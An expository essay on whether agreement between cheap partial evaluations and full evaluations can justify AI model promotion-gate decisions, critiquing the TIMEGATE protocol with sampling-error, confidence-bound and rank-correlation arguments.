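# Whether Agreement Between Partial and Full Evaluation Can Certify a Gate Decision Under Distribution Shift

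## Gates, partial evaluation and distribution shift

A promotion gate is a rule that decides whether a new version of an AI model replaces the one in use. In each cycle, a team retrains or adjusts the model to produce a new version, called the candidate, and tests it. If the candidate's score reaches a threshold, the gate promotes it; otherwise the gate holds it and the old version stays. The full test is often slow and expensive, so teams look for a smaller one to run in its place. They tend to trust the smaller test if it led to the same decisions as the full test in earlier cycles. But models and data change between cycles, so the two tests may not keep agreeing.

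*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, defines a gate as a set of conditions that the team writes down before it sees any scores. Fixing the conditions in advance protects the team from wishful readings of the results. The guide's sample gate requires at least 500 test items, a formatting-error rate of about 5% or less, and an improvement over the base model that exceeds a set allowance for random variation. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026), a study of systems that detect network intrusions, the gate comes after retraining and before the new model replaces the old one, so rejecting a candidate doesn't save the work of training it. The simplest gate compares one score with one fixed number, and more complex gates do this for several measures.

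The full evaluation is the complete test, and the team uses its decision as the reference. Running it can take a lot of time and money, especially for AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using tools. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studies an agent that answers questions about data for tens of thousands of monthly users. One run of its 519-question test takes about three hours, and the data set holds 574 runs from 52 days, or roughly 1,700 hours of testing. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the cost of a single pass over several software benchmarks, using figures collected in June 2026. For three leading models, SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues to fix) cost between $715 and $935, and a benchmark of similar size that includes images cost up to $2,270. A development cycle can involve dozens of passes, and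 thirty passes at $800 each cost $24,000. Costs vary widely with the model and the software around it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a median of $163 for a run of SWE-bench Verified, with costs per task ranging from $0.08 to $32.

### Four kinds of partial evaluation

A partial evaluation is any test that replaces the full one and takes fewer resources. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, gives the general form. The full evaluation collects an outcome for every unit of the test and combines the outcomes into a score. The partial evaluation collects outcomes for a subset that takes fewer resources to test, may add side information such as the results of earlier models, and estimates the full score from what it has collected. By this definition, it succeeds if the estimate falls within a set tolerance of the full result and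 takes fewer resources to produce.

A gate needs the partial score to fall on the same side of the threshold as the full score. A three-point error does no harm to a candidate far above the threshold but can reverse the decision on one just above it. Most published results concern errors in scores or rankings, so they do not directly give the rate of correct gate decisions. The study by She and Lin did not measure release decisions, and they make the same point about its results.

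The simplest partial evaluation is a random sample of the full test's items. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) used one because running every item on local hardware would have taken about 200 days. It tested every model on the same 200 randomly chosen problems from the 1,319 in GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. This and similar cuts elsewhere reduced the total time to about a week. In She and Lin's data, the pass rate on 200 random questions out of 519 differed from the full pass rate by 1.79 percentage points on average. Random sampling is attractive because chance alone picks the items, so the likely error can be calculated from sampling theory without any knowledge of earlier models.

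Teams with a long record of past evaluations can instead use earlier models' results to choose a subset. The record shows which items nearly every model passes, which nearly every model fails, and which tend to be passed or failed together. She and Lin estimated each question's difficulty from past runs, sorted the questions by difficulty, cut the list into equal bands and took the middle question of each band. With 200 questions, this reduced the average error from 1.79 points to about 1.4. However, at 200 questions and above, subsets built by clustering questions with similar histories did worse than random ones. All such methods assume that the patterns in earlier models' results will hold for the next candidate.

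A cheaper instrument, such as an AI judge, saves money on scoring. An AI judge is a language model that grades answers in place of a human expert or a more expensive model. Even if it grades every item, the score may be wrong. If the judge favours long answers, grading ten times as many answers does not reduce that error. One remedy in the survey by Ling and colleagues is to have humans also label a small share of the items and use those labels to correct the judge's score. In a related arrangement for safety testing, models covered by OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* go through "scalable evaluations" before deployment. These measure proxies for dangerous capabilities against levels set in advance, and the company also weighs costlier evidence such as attacks by human experts. Unlike in an ordinary gate, high scores on these evaluations count against release.

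A team can also stop a run early at either of two levels. Shi and colleagues stop individual tasks. Their system compares an agent's behaviour during a task with past runs by other agents, and ends the task once success or failure looks sufficiently certain. The predicted outcome then counts toward the score as if it were real. On three benchmarks, the predictions were right 89% to 97% of the time, and each agent's overall success rate changed by one to two points on average.

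*ParEvalLayer* (Huang and Shen, 2026) stops the whole evaluation after some of its tasks. Huang and Shen replayed completed public comparisons between pairs of agents to see how soon the final verdict was safe to report. Under their rule, 15% to 25% of the tasks sufficed on three benchmarks, but SWE-bench Verified needed 90%. They also describe how an early lead can mislead. Suppose a team wants a gain of five points on 100 tasks and sees a large gain after 25. If all 25 came from the same family of software projects, the lead may vanish once the other tasks finish. The first tasks to finish are a random sample only if the team randomized the task order and waited for the slow ones.

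### Standard error, confidence bounds and a running example

Suppose a full test has 2,000 items, each marked right or wrong, and a gate has a threshold of 0.80. The partial evaluation uses 200 of those items, drawn at random without replacement, and the same threshold.

Two different draws of 200 items will usually give the same candidate slightly different scores. The standard error measures how far such scores typically fall from the full score. It is the standard deviation of the sample score over all the draws the team might have made. For a candidate whose full score is 0.80, the usual formula gives √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or about 0.028. That formula applies to an unlimited supply of items. Here the sample covers a tenth of the test, which leaves less unknown, so a finite-population correction reduces the figure. The correction factor is √((2,000 − 200) / (2,000 − 1)), or about 0.949.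 *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) includes this factor in its theory of sampling error. The corrected standard error is about 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

This sampling error is large compared with the margins that often decide a gate. A candidate with a full score of 0.81 should pass a threshold of 0.80, yet a random sample of 200 items would put it below 0.80 roughly one time in three. The errors don't necessarily average out across candidates either. Ling, Zhong and colleagues point out that modern models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so an easy sample raises all their scores together. A team that reuses one sample in every cycle carries this error from one cycle to the next.

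A one-sided confidence bound uses the standard error to give a cautious estimate of the full score. The bound is one-sided because each gate decision can be wrong in only one direction. A 95% lower bound is calculated from the sample by a method that, over many repeated draws, gives a number above the full score at most 5% of the time. For a sample of this size, the usual approximation subtracts 1.645 standard errors from the sample score, or about 0.044 near the threshold. A sample score of 0.85 then gives a lower bound of about 0.806, which is above the threshold. A sample score of 0.83 gives 0.786, which is below it, so the full score could plausibly lie on either side. An upper bound adds the margin instead of subtracting it, and supports a decision to hold when the result is below the threshold.

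Stricter bounds avoid the approximation but give a wider margin of error. *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences* (2026) gives such a bound for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions. With 95% confidence, a model's score on a random 5,000 questions is within 1.54 points of its full score, whatever the model. The ordinary two-sided calculation for a model scoring 0.80 would give about 0.9 points.

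The simple formulas also assume that items are drawn at random one by one. Tests often contain families of related items, and a sample that takes whole families at a time holds less information than its size suggests. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) shows that the standard interval can then fail badly, using a mathematics test that generates its problems from templates. When the same number of problems came from fewer and fewer templates, the true spread of the scores tripled while the calculated interval stayed about as wide, and the share of intervals that contained the right answer fell from 0.99 to 0.54. In the running example, each of the 2,000 items has the same chance of selection, regardless of its family, so the figure of 0.027 still holds.

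Agreement between partial and full evaluation supports a claim about the full test only. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the test's items as a random sample from an unlimited supply of possible items, so even the full score is an estimate. With 2,000 independent items and a score of 0.80, its standard error is about 0.009. Running every item removes the error that comes from partial evaluation but does not remove this standard error.

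### Four things that can shift

In statistics, a distribution describes which cases occur and how often. A distribution shift is a change in that mix between the time a team gathers evidence and the time it relies on that evidence. Four things can shift around a gate.

The candidates may change, for example when a team that has spent months on small adjustments to one model moves to a new base model or training method. *Random Is Almost Enough?* tests its sampling method on three such changes: models that score in a different range, models from another family, and models released later. In the running example, candidates might start scoring 0.81 instead of around 0.90, and the partial and full decisions are more likely to differ at that lower score.

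Test data can shift even when the candidates barely change. The team may retire items that have become too easy, add new ones, or refresh the test from recent user traffic. Unlike a fresh random sample of the new test, a subset that the team chose from the old items does not reflect these changes.

The scoring instrument may also change, for example when a supplier updates the model behind an AI judge or someone rewrites the grading prompt. For agents, the harness, which is the software that runs them and records their results, can change too. In their survey, Ling and colleagues advise teams to use the same judges, prompts, settings and harness in the full and partial evaluations, and to assess any change to them separately. If only one of the two evaluations changes, scores that used to match can differ even when the candidate and the items are the same.

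Finally, the gap between the full test and real use can widen. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, separately estimates accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions and accuracy across the wider population of questions like them. Real use can differ even more, because users bring tasks unlike any in the test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that the company had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed, and the company paused access. A partial evaluation whose results matched those evaluations perfectly would have missed the failures too.

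Suppose a team has run both evaluations for thirty cycles, and both led to the same decision to promote or hold every time. The team now wants to run only the 200 items. *TIMEGATE* (Chakraborty, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that would allow this after enough agreement. After the switch, a partial decision that the full evaluation would have reversed goes undetected, because nobody runs the full evaluation in that cycle. This is a silent wrong decision. If the candidates, the items, the scoring or the real use of the model then shifts, does the agreement seen before the shift provide any evidence about a decision made after it?

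## A protocol that relies on past agreement

A team that wants to stop running the full evaluation needs rules for when to stop and when to start again. Chakraborty and colleagues published one such set of rules, TIMEGATE, in May 2026. It is for teams that repeatedly retrain a model and must divide a fixed time window in each cycle, for example two hours, between labelling data, training and evaluation. On one dataset, extra labelling improved the model 2.3 times as much as extra training, but the savings they measured come from evaluation.

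The evaluation rules depend on a signal, M, which is set after each cycle in which the team has run both the partial and full evaluations. M is 1 if the two decisions were the same and 0 if they differed. With a threshold of 0.80, a partial score of 0.91 and a full score of 0.84 give M=1, while 0.79 and 0.81 give M=0. M doesn't record the gap between the scores or the direction of a disagreement, so a wrong promotion and a wrong hold both count as 0.

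Since M compares two decisions, a team learns its value only after running the full evaluation. The paper accordingly describes M as an audit statistic, a record of how the partial evaluation did in the cycles where someone checked, and not as a certificate for the current cycle's decision. The appendix is less careful and says that M=1 "certifies" that a sample of a benchmark gives the same decision as the whole. That is true of a cycle in which both evaluations ran, but by then the team has the full result and no longer needs the sample.

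For the partial evaluation, they used fixed random slices of the test rather than picking informative items, because they wanted M to measure only whether the slice was large enough. A team that prefers a chosen subset can calculate M in the same way.

### The four phases

The protocol has four parameters. K is the number of calibration cycles, α is the share of the test that the partial evaluation covers, N is the number of cycles from one audit to the next, and ε is a margin around the threshold. The simulation used K=10, α=0.10, ε=0.02 and several values of N.

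In each of the K cycles of the calibration phase, the team runs both evaluations and records M. The recommended minimum is five cycles, though how much five or ten agreements can prove is a separate question. If the agreement rate is high enough, the partial-only phase begins, and the team tests each candidate on only a fraction α of the items and acts on the result.

The partial-only phase has two exceptions, each of which counts as a phase of the protocol. The first is an audit, called a sentinel: every N cycles, the team also runs the full evaluation to check whether the decisions still agree. The second is the boundary fallback, which applies when a partial score lies within ε of the threshold. The team then runs the full evaluation in that cycle and follows its decision.

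The running example fits these settings, since 200 items are a tenth of 2,000. After ten cycles of calibration, the team would promote a candidate that scores 0.85 on the 200 items and hold one that scores 0.75. The team would run a candidate that scores 0.81 on all 2,000 items, because the fallback band runs from 0.78 to 0.82. The margin of 0.02 is a little narrower than the standard error of a score on 200 items, which is 0.027.

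### Agreement in the experiments

The first experiments used Adult, a table of US census records, to train XGBoost, a model that combines many small decision trees, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The experiments imitated messy data by flipping up to 15% of the training labels, deleting 5% of the values and adding random noise. They covered 41 ways of dividing the time window, two sets of slice sizes and three random seeds. The smallest slice was 5% of the test. To pass the gate, a candidate needed an F1 score of at least 0.50 and a gain of at least 0.02. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives that it finds. The partial and full decisions agreed in all 738 comparisons.

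That number overstates the evidence. Forty-one time splits, two sets of slices and three seeds make 246 combinations, and 738 is exactly three times 246, which would fit three partial slices per combination. Many of the comparisons therefore probably test the same model, or nearly the same one. The threshold was also easy to clear. In a smaller experiment on the same data, with five seeds, raising the F1 threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 reduced agreement from five out of five to four out of five. The seed that disagreed had a full F1 score of 0.716, just above the new threshold and far above the old one.

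The smaller experiment also tested a gate with a fairness condition, which limited the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model predicts to be high earners. In the strict version, a candidate needed an F1 score of at least 0.70 and a gap of at most 0.15. The authors report the same agreement rate as before, 0.80, with disagreement on the same seed. They conclude that M works for gates with several conditions.

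The reported figures are not quite consistent. That seed had a gap of 0.189 on the full test, so the full evaluation holds the candidate. If the partial evaluation disagreed under the F1 condition alone, its F1 score must have been below 0.70, so it holds the candidate too. The two joint decisions then agree, though for different reasons, and the agreement rate should be five out of five. The reported rate makes sense only if the paper counted agreement for each measure separately, or if the two gates used different slices.

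The language model experiment used LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model must label as positive or negative. The model was trained with QLoRA, a lightweight method that adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Twelve of the time splits fit into the two-hour window, and running each with three seeds gave 36 runs. Accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.96. At a threshold of 0.80, the two decisions agreed in 35 of the 36 runs.

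Agreement in 35 of 36 runs could simply mean that nearly every candidate was far from the threshold. To check, the paper recalculates M for the same runs with seven thresholds between 0.50 and 0.95 and four slices between 10% and 50% of the test. All decisions agreed in 11 of the 28 combinations. The agreement rate ranged from 0.81 to 1.00, with a mean of 0.96. The lowest rate came from the highest threshold and the smallest slice, where the decisions differed in seven of 36 runs.

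M falls as the gate becomes harder, but not as steadily as the paper describes. At a threshold of 0.60, the 10% slice disagreed with the full test in two runs. At 0.70, it agreed in all 36, while the 50% slice disagreed in two. A single run changes the rate by almost 0.03, so small differences between combinations mean little. The only clear drop is at 0.95, close to the models' best accuracy. The paper describes SST-2 as a fairly saturated test for this model and predicts lower agreement on more varied tasks, where more candidates will score near the threshold.

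### What the 100-cycle simulation cost

A simulation ran the whole protocol for 100 cycles, drawing candidates from a pool of 36 finished LLaMA runs, so some runs must have come up several times. The runs were separate training experiments, so the candidates did not build on one another as they would in a real series of updates.

If one full evaluation counts as one unit and a 10% slice as 0.1, the ten calibration cycles, which need both, use 11 units. Partial evaluation in the other 90 cycles adds 9. With N=10, those 90 cycles include nine audits, which add another 9. Five candidates landed in the fallback band and needed the full test, which adds 5 more. The total is 34 units, 66% less than the 100 units needed to run the full evaluation every cycle.

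The same sum reproduces all five totals that Chakraborty and colleagues report for different audit periods:

| N | Calibration | Partial tests | Audits | Fallbacks | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11 | 9 | 18 | 5 | 43 | 57% |
| 10 | 11 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 34 | 66% |
| 20 | 11 | 9 | 4 | 5 | 29 | 71% |
| 50 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 26 | 74% |
| 100 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 75% |

The last row contains no audits, because the first would be due after the simulation ends. Its 75% saving applies to a team that calibrates once and never checks again, except near the threshold. On a benchmark that costs $800 a pass, 100 full evaluations cost $80,000. The protocol would reduce this to $20,000 without audits and to $27,200 with N=10, so the nine audits cost $7,200.

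The paper also gives a formula for the amount of evaluation per cycle after calibration, α + 1/N. With these settings it equals 0.20 units, which would be a reduction of 80%. The formula leaves out the fallbacks. With five fallbacks in 90 cycles, the amount is about 0.26 units per cycle and the reduction is 74%.

Fallbacks could take much more compute on a harder test. Huang and Shen's stopping rule gives no verdict when the evidence is too thin. After a quarter of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, it had reached no verdict in about 94% of the comparisons between agents. Their rule is stricter than a fixed margin of 0.02, but a protocol that sent every undecided comparison to the full evaluation would save almost no compute.

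On actual hardware, the 10% slice took 10.9% of the time and used 10.7% of the energy of the full test, so both fell roughly in proportion to the number of items. The savings were only 6.4 seconds and 0.41 watt-hours per candidate because SST-2 is a short test. According to the paper, relative savings are likely to be smaller for evaluations that spend much of their time loading data, such as searches through large video collections.

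They report that the simulation produced no silent wrong promotions at any value of N. They explain in the appendix that this result follows from the pool and that the protocol does not guarantee it. Every run used data from the same fixed distribution, so there was no shift to detect. In their sweep, partial and full decisions agreed in all 36 runs at the simulation's settings, a threshold of 0.80 and a 10% slice. The single disagreement at this threshold appears only with the 20% and 30% slices. If the simulation used the same slices as the sweep, no draw from the pool could have led to a wrong decision. A team that ran only the slice, without calibration, audits or fallbacks, would have used 10 units and also made no silent wrong promotions.

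The simulation therefore provides good evidence about costs but almost none about safety. Huang and Shen likewise say that their own replays of finished benchmark runs do not establish a guarantee for live use. TIMEGATE appeared in July 2026 at *Continual Adaptation at Scale*, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML. The workshop abstract still lists "no silent mis-promotions" among the results, without the explanation about the pool.

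### Wrong holds are silent too

The simulation result covers only wrong promotions. Chakraborty and colleagues worry less about false negatives, in which the partial evaluation holds a candidate that the full evaluation would promote. They write that such an error merely triggers a full evaluation, but this is true only near the threshold, where the fallback applies, and in calibration and audit cycles, when the full evaluation runs anyway. Suppose that, in any other cycle of the partial-only phase, a candidate would score 0.82 on the full test but scores 0.77 on the slice, which is outside the fallback band. The team then wrongly holds the candidate, and no full evaluation runs to reveal the error.

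A team could make the statement true by running the full evaluation after every partial hold. If the team held 18 of the 90 candidates based on the slice, the extra tests could add as many as 18 units. That would raise the total from 34 to 52 and reduce the saving from 66% to 48%.

One wrong hold usually does less harm than one wrong promotion, because users keep a model that already works. But a long series of wrong holds can be harmful. If an AI judge in the partial evaluation became stricter after an update, the gate might reject good candidates for months, and the team would conclude that its training had stopped working.

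*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) describes the same blind spot in gates that use offline tests to decide whether to ship a change, kill it, or try it on real users in a randomized experiment. The team measures real outcomes only for the changes it tests in experiments. If the offline test stops predicting success among the shipped changes, those experiments can look exactly as they did before. Schultzberg proposes also running the experiment on a random sample of the changes that would have been shipped and, if necessary, of those that would have been killed. TIMEGATE's audits also cover both kinds of decision, because they run every N cycles regardless of the partial score. Its fallbacks resemble the gate's ordinary experiments and don't check decisions far from the threshold.

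Wrong holds can also be the more common error, as in one replay by Huang and Shen, who count false promotions and false rejections separately. On tau-bench, a test of agents that deal with customers, they ran the cheapest tasks first and forced a verdict after a quarter of the tasks. With a required gain of five points, five of the comparisons between two agents should have ended in promotion, but four of those ended in rejection. With a required gain of ten points, two should have ended in promotion, and both ended in rejection.

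The one disagreement in the LLaMA experiment was probably also a wrong hold, although the paper describes the run's score of 0.8027 as just below the threshold of 0.80, when it is above it. A score of 0.8027 corresponds to 700 correct answers out of the 872 in the full test, and the gate requires 698. If 0.8027 is the full score, the full evaluation promotes the candidate, so the partial evaluation must have held it. The fallback would have caught this error if the partial score was between 0.78 and 0.80, which triggers the full test, but not if it was below 0.78.

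### Limits and proposed remedies

The paper acknowledges that its evidence is narrow. It tests two types of model on one dataset each and simulates no more than 100 cycles. A team in a new field would need its own calibration data to choose α, N and ε. Gates that combine quality with fairness, speed and cost would need a calibrated threshold for each measure. The cost figures also assume identical hardware.

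The authors are more optimistic about AI agents. Agents tend to have many rare kinds of failure, and the authors expect these to show up as M=0, which they call a safety feature. A new failure can produce M=0 only in cycles where both evaluations run, and even then it often won't. Suppose a new failure affects ten of the 2,000 items in the running example. A random sample of 200 items will miss all ten about 35% of the time. If the team runs the full test, ten more failures lower the score by only half a point, so both evaluations will usually still reach the same decision and M will stay at 1.

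The authors consider distribution shift the most consequential limitation. All their data came from fixed distributions, so the simulation shows how the phases fit together but does not test whether the protocol detects a shift. If a shift came soon after calibration, the partial and full decisions could start to disagree while the team kept relying on the old agreement. The authors estimate that detection would take at most one audit period, N cycles, which assumes that the first audit after the shift reveals it.

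They propose three remedies. A team that expects shifts can audit more often, though with N=5 the simulated saving drops to 57%. It can also widen ε, so that more candidates near the threshold take the full test. The third remedy is rolling recalibration, in which the team tracks the agreement rate over recent cycles and resumes running both evaluations whenever that rate falls below a target. The authors consider this the principled solution, but they did not test it. It would also have little new data, because after calibration new values of M come only from audits and fallbacks, and with N=10 there are only ten audits in a hundred cycles.

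The authors consider measuring M under controlled shifts the most important next step, either on benchmarks with built-in shifts or by adding artificial drift to SST-2. No such follow-up seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In October, Schultzberg still listed behaviour under distribution shift and how often to audit among the open problems for gates that rely on offline tests.

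## What an agreement rate shows

TIMEGATE lets a team stop running the full evaluation once the partial one has led to the same decision often enough. The strength of this evidence depends on which candidates were evaluated and how many independent cycles the record covers. Even a noisy partial evaluation can agree with the full one in every cycle if all the candidates are far from the threshold, while a much more precise one can disagree often if they are all close to it.

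### An average over candidates

A candidate's partial score, which has standard error σ, equals its full score plus a sampling error. If the full score is above the threshold by a distance d, the partial and full decisions differ only when the error lowers the score by more than d. If the full score is below the threshold by d, they differ only when the error raises the score by at least d. With a few hundred items, the error roughly follows a normal distribution centred on zero, so disagreement is equally likely in both cases. The chance of agreement is about Φ(d/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

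In the running example, with a threshold of 0.80 and a random 200 of 2,000 items, σ is about 0.027. That gives these chances:

| Distance from the threshold | Chance that the decisions agree |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% |
| 1 point | 65% |
| 2 points | 77% |
| 3 points | 87% |
| 5 points | 97% |
| 10 points | over 99.9% |

Over many cycles, the agreement rate tends towards the average of these chances across the candidates that the team tests:

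agreement rate = average over candidates of Φ(|s − t| / σ)

Suppose the candidates' full scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.04. The average agreement rate is then about 98%. If the mean drops to 0.82 while the standard deviation, test, sample size and threshold stay the same, the average falls to about 83%. It falls because the share of candidates within two standard errors of the threshold rises from about one in eight to about three in four. Both agreement rates assume that σ is 0.027 for every candidate. It is actually a little smaller at higher scores, but allowing for this changes each rate by less than half a percentage point.

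TIMEGATE's language model runs were an easy case of this kind. The nine runs with the least labelled data averaged 0.70 accuracy, and the averages for the other amounts of data ranged from 0.88 to 0.95. The smallest slice had 87 sentences, which gives a standard error of about 0.04 near the threshold of 0.80. Every average was therefore roughly two standard errors or more from the threshold, so the formula would predict high agreement.

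Educational testers face the same problem when they apply a pass mark to scores that contain measurement error. Rudner (2005), in *Expected Classification Accuracy*, gives a procedure for tabulating true scores against expected ones and applies it to state assessment data. Such a table is useful for a gate because it counts wrong promotions and wrong holds separately, whereas an agreement rate combines them.

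With scores around 0.82, the partial and full evaluations disagree on 17% of decisions, with about 7% wrongly promoted and 10% wrongly held. The full evaluation would hold 31% of the candidates, so the partial evaluation wrongly promotes nearly a quarter of those it should hold.

With scores around 0.90, the full evaluation would hold only about one candidate in 160, and the partial evaluation promotes more than a third of these. Such errors barely lower the agreement rate, which is 98%, because so few candidates are bad. A team that promoted every candidate without any test would agree with the full evaluation 99.4% of the time, more often than the partial evaluation does.

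Real records can be just as lopsided. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) uses the same kind of replay as *ParEvalLayer*. One check used 276 pairs of systems on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software issues, and counted each pair in one direction only. The full benchmark favoured the tested system in 275 pairs and the other system in one. Huang notes that this gives little support for estimating how often the partial run wrongly favours the tested system.

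### Agreement at each distance

A team can learn more by measuring agreement separately at each distance. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) does this for comparisons between two models. It studies micro-benchmarks, which are very small subsets of a benchmark, sometimes with only ten items. The paper groups pairs of models by their difference in accuracy on the full benchmark, with each group half a point wide. Within each group, it measures how often the micro-benchmark ranks the two models in the same order as the full benchmark. This gives a curve of agreement against the difference in accuracy.

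The minimum detectable ability difference summarizes the curve. It is the smallest difference between two models on the full benchmark at which the micro-benchmark ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. The 80% threshold comes from the conventions of statistical power analysis, which estimates how large an effect an experiment can reliably detect.

Yauney and colleagues used published results for several hundred models on four benchmarks. In most experiments, they had results from 300 models available for choosing items and tested on 50 other models. They repeated this with 50 random splits and compared four ways of choosing items with two kinds of random sampling.

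With ten items, no method could reliably rank similar models. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with about 12,000 questions, the methods put models two points apart in the right order at most 65% of the time. To rank models reliably, the best method needed a difference of 3.5 points on this benchmark and about six on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Simple random sampling needed 20 points on MMLU.

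Results improved steadily as the number of items grew. At around 250 items, random sampling did about as well as the more elaborate methods on the three larger benchmarks, and all the methods could detect differences of two points or less. With 500 items from MMLU-Pro, many methods, including random sampling, correctly ranked models two points apart more than 90% of the time.

Similar models, like those in the running example, are harder to rank. Yauney and colleagues compared 32 models with eight billion parameters each, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 items, every method needed a difference of at least five points to rank a pair reliably, but 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. With 1,000 items, most methods still needed two points, which excluded 21% of the pairs. With 25 items, two-thirds of the top model's comparisons were above the detectable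 difference, compared with only one-third for a model in the middle of the ranking. A micro-benchmark can therefore find the best model in a group and still be unreliable for most of the others.

A gate that promotes a candidate only if it beats the current model makes this kind of comparison. When both models answer the same items, an easy sample tends to raise both scores, so their order can stay the same. With a fixed threshold, an easy sample raises the candidate's score but not the threshold, so the figures for pairs don't carry over directly.

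In the running example, the formula gives an 80% chance of agreement when a candidate is 0.84 standard errors from the threshold. That is 4.7 points with 50 items, 2.3 points with 200 and 1.3 points with 500. An 80% standard is lenient for a gate, since it allows one wrong decision in five at that distance. To reach 95% with 200 items, a candidate must be 4.4 points from the threshold.

Some studies group all pairs above a minimum difference, which makes their results look better than a curve would. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests a system that predicts a model's scores on benchmarks it has not run. Across about 531,000 pairs, the system predicted the right order for 88.0% of pairs at least two points apart and 92.1% of pairs at least five points apart. The second group includes pairs much further apart, so the rate for pairs only five points apart is probably lower than 92.1%.

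Huang shows that the sample a team needs depends strongly on the decision. For each benchmark, Huang looked for the smallest share of tasks that met several targets at once, including an error rate of at most 5% in each direction and no more than 25% of comparisons left inconclusive. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks were not enough when the question was which system scored higher. When the tested system had to win by more than five points, 55% of the tasks were enough, and for ten points, 35% were. A difference of one task can settle which system scored higher, so many pairs are very close to that threshold.

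A team can report high agreement by mistake if it counts only the comparisons where the partial evaluation reached a decision, because this leaves out the difficult cases. In the same replays, after a quarter of the tasks on SWE-bench Lite, the partial run met the error targets but had reached no conclusion in 56% of the comparisons. The equivalent mistake for TIMEGATE would be to leave out the cycles in the fallback band and present the agreement rate for the remaining cycles as the rate for all candidates.

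### Good rankings and wrong decisions

Many studies of partial evaluation report rank correlation instead of agreement. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings match, with 1 for identical orderings, but it can be a poor guide to decisions. With ten items, one of the methods that Yauney and colleagues tested had a rank correlation of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, a small set of graduate-level science questions. Yet its minimum detectable difference was about six points on both.

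Ye and Zhang (2026) prove in *PruneShift* that near-perfect rank correlation can accompany a large loss. They study structured pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing whole components. There are too many combinations to test each one, so developers choose among them using a score that takes little compute. In their proof, the best of N options has a loss of 0, the second-best has a loss of M, and all the others are worse. The score swaps the first two and ranks everything else correctly, so the developer chooses the second-best option and incurs a loss of M.

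The two usual measures of rank correlation hardly register the swap:

- Spearman's correlation is 1 − 12 / (N(N² − 1)).
- Kendall's correlation is 1 − 4 / (N(N − 1)).

With ten options, these correlations are 0.988 and 0.956. With 100, they are 0.99999 and 0.9996. The typical error of the partial evaluation's score, M√(2/N), shrinks towards zero as N grows. But the loss from the decision remains M, which can be any size, so relative to M the harm stays at its maximum however close the correlation gets to 1. Ye and Zhang add that correlation is still useful but cannot guarantee the choice of the best option without further conditions.

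In their construction, the developer still gets the second-best option. A promotion gate can do worse, even with a perfect ranking. Suppose the 200 items are easier than the full test, so every candidate scores exactly three points higher on them. The rank correlation between the partial and full scores is 1, but the gate wrongly promotes every candidate whose full score is at least 0.77 and below 0.80. If all the candidates are in that range, the partial and full evaluations never agree on whether to promote.

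In one experiment, Ye and Zhang similarly found that accurate scores did not ensure good decisions. They applied a published pruning method to OPT-125M, a small language model. In 68 of 75 comparisons, the method's low-compute score was more accurate near the options the method selected than across options in general. They then tested the selected options against fixed alternatives on new documents. Of the 25 results, 24 were inconclusive and one favoured the alternative.

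They also give a condition under which the proxy score is guaranteed to select the best option: its error never exceeds ε, and the best option beats every other by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because the scores of both options being compared can be wrong. A fixed threshold has no error of its own, so a candidate only needs to be more than ε away from it. However, the condition can be very strict. It never held in a controlled experiment with 73,728 trials, although the proxy score still selected the best option in 18% of them. The guarantee again depends on distances, which neither a rank correlation nor an overall agreement rate measures.

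### What a run of agreements can prove

A team can observe the number of agreements in its calibration cycles, but not its true agreement rate. If the cycles are independent and each has the same chance p of agreement, that number follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in repeated tosses of a biased coin.

The exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) bound gives a cautious estimate of p from this count. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which a record at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% chance. Any lower value would make such a record less likely. If there are no disagreements in n cycles, the chance is pⁿ, so the bound is the value of p for which pⁿ = 0.05. For ten cycles, the bound is 0.74.

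| Record | Agreement rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | above 55% |
| 10 of 10 | above 74% |
| 35 of 36 | above about 87% |
| 59 of 59 | above 95% |
| 149 of 149 | above 98% |
| 299 of 299 | above 99% |

Ten agreements in ten cycles are therefore compatible with a true rate of 75%, which would make one decision in four wrong. The first row is the minimum calibration TIMEGATE recommends, and the second is the length its simulation used. To show a rate above 98%, a team needs 149 agreements without a miss. With one miss, it needs 235 agreements in 236 cycles.

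Chakraborty and colleagues give 98% as an example of the rate a team might require before it switches to partial evaluation, but they apply it to the observed rate. In ten cycles, the observed rate can exceed 98% only if all ten decisions agree. A gate with a true rate of 83%, as in the harder version of the running example, would pass this check about 16% of the time with ten cycles and about 39% of the time with five.

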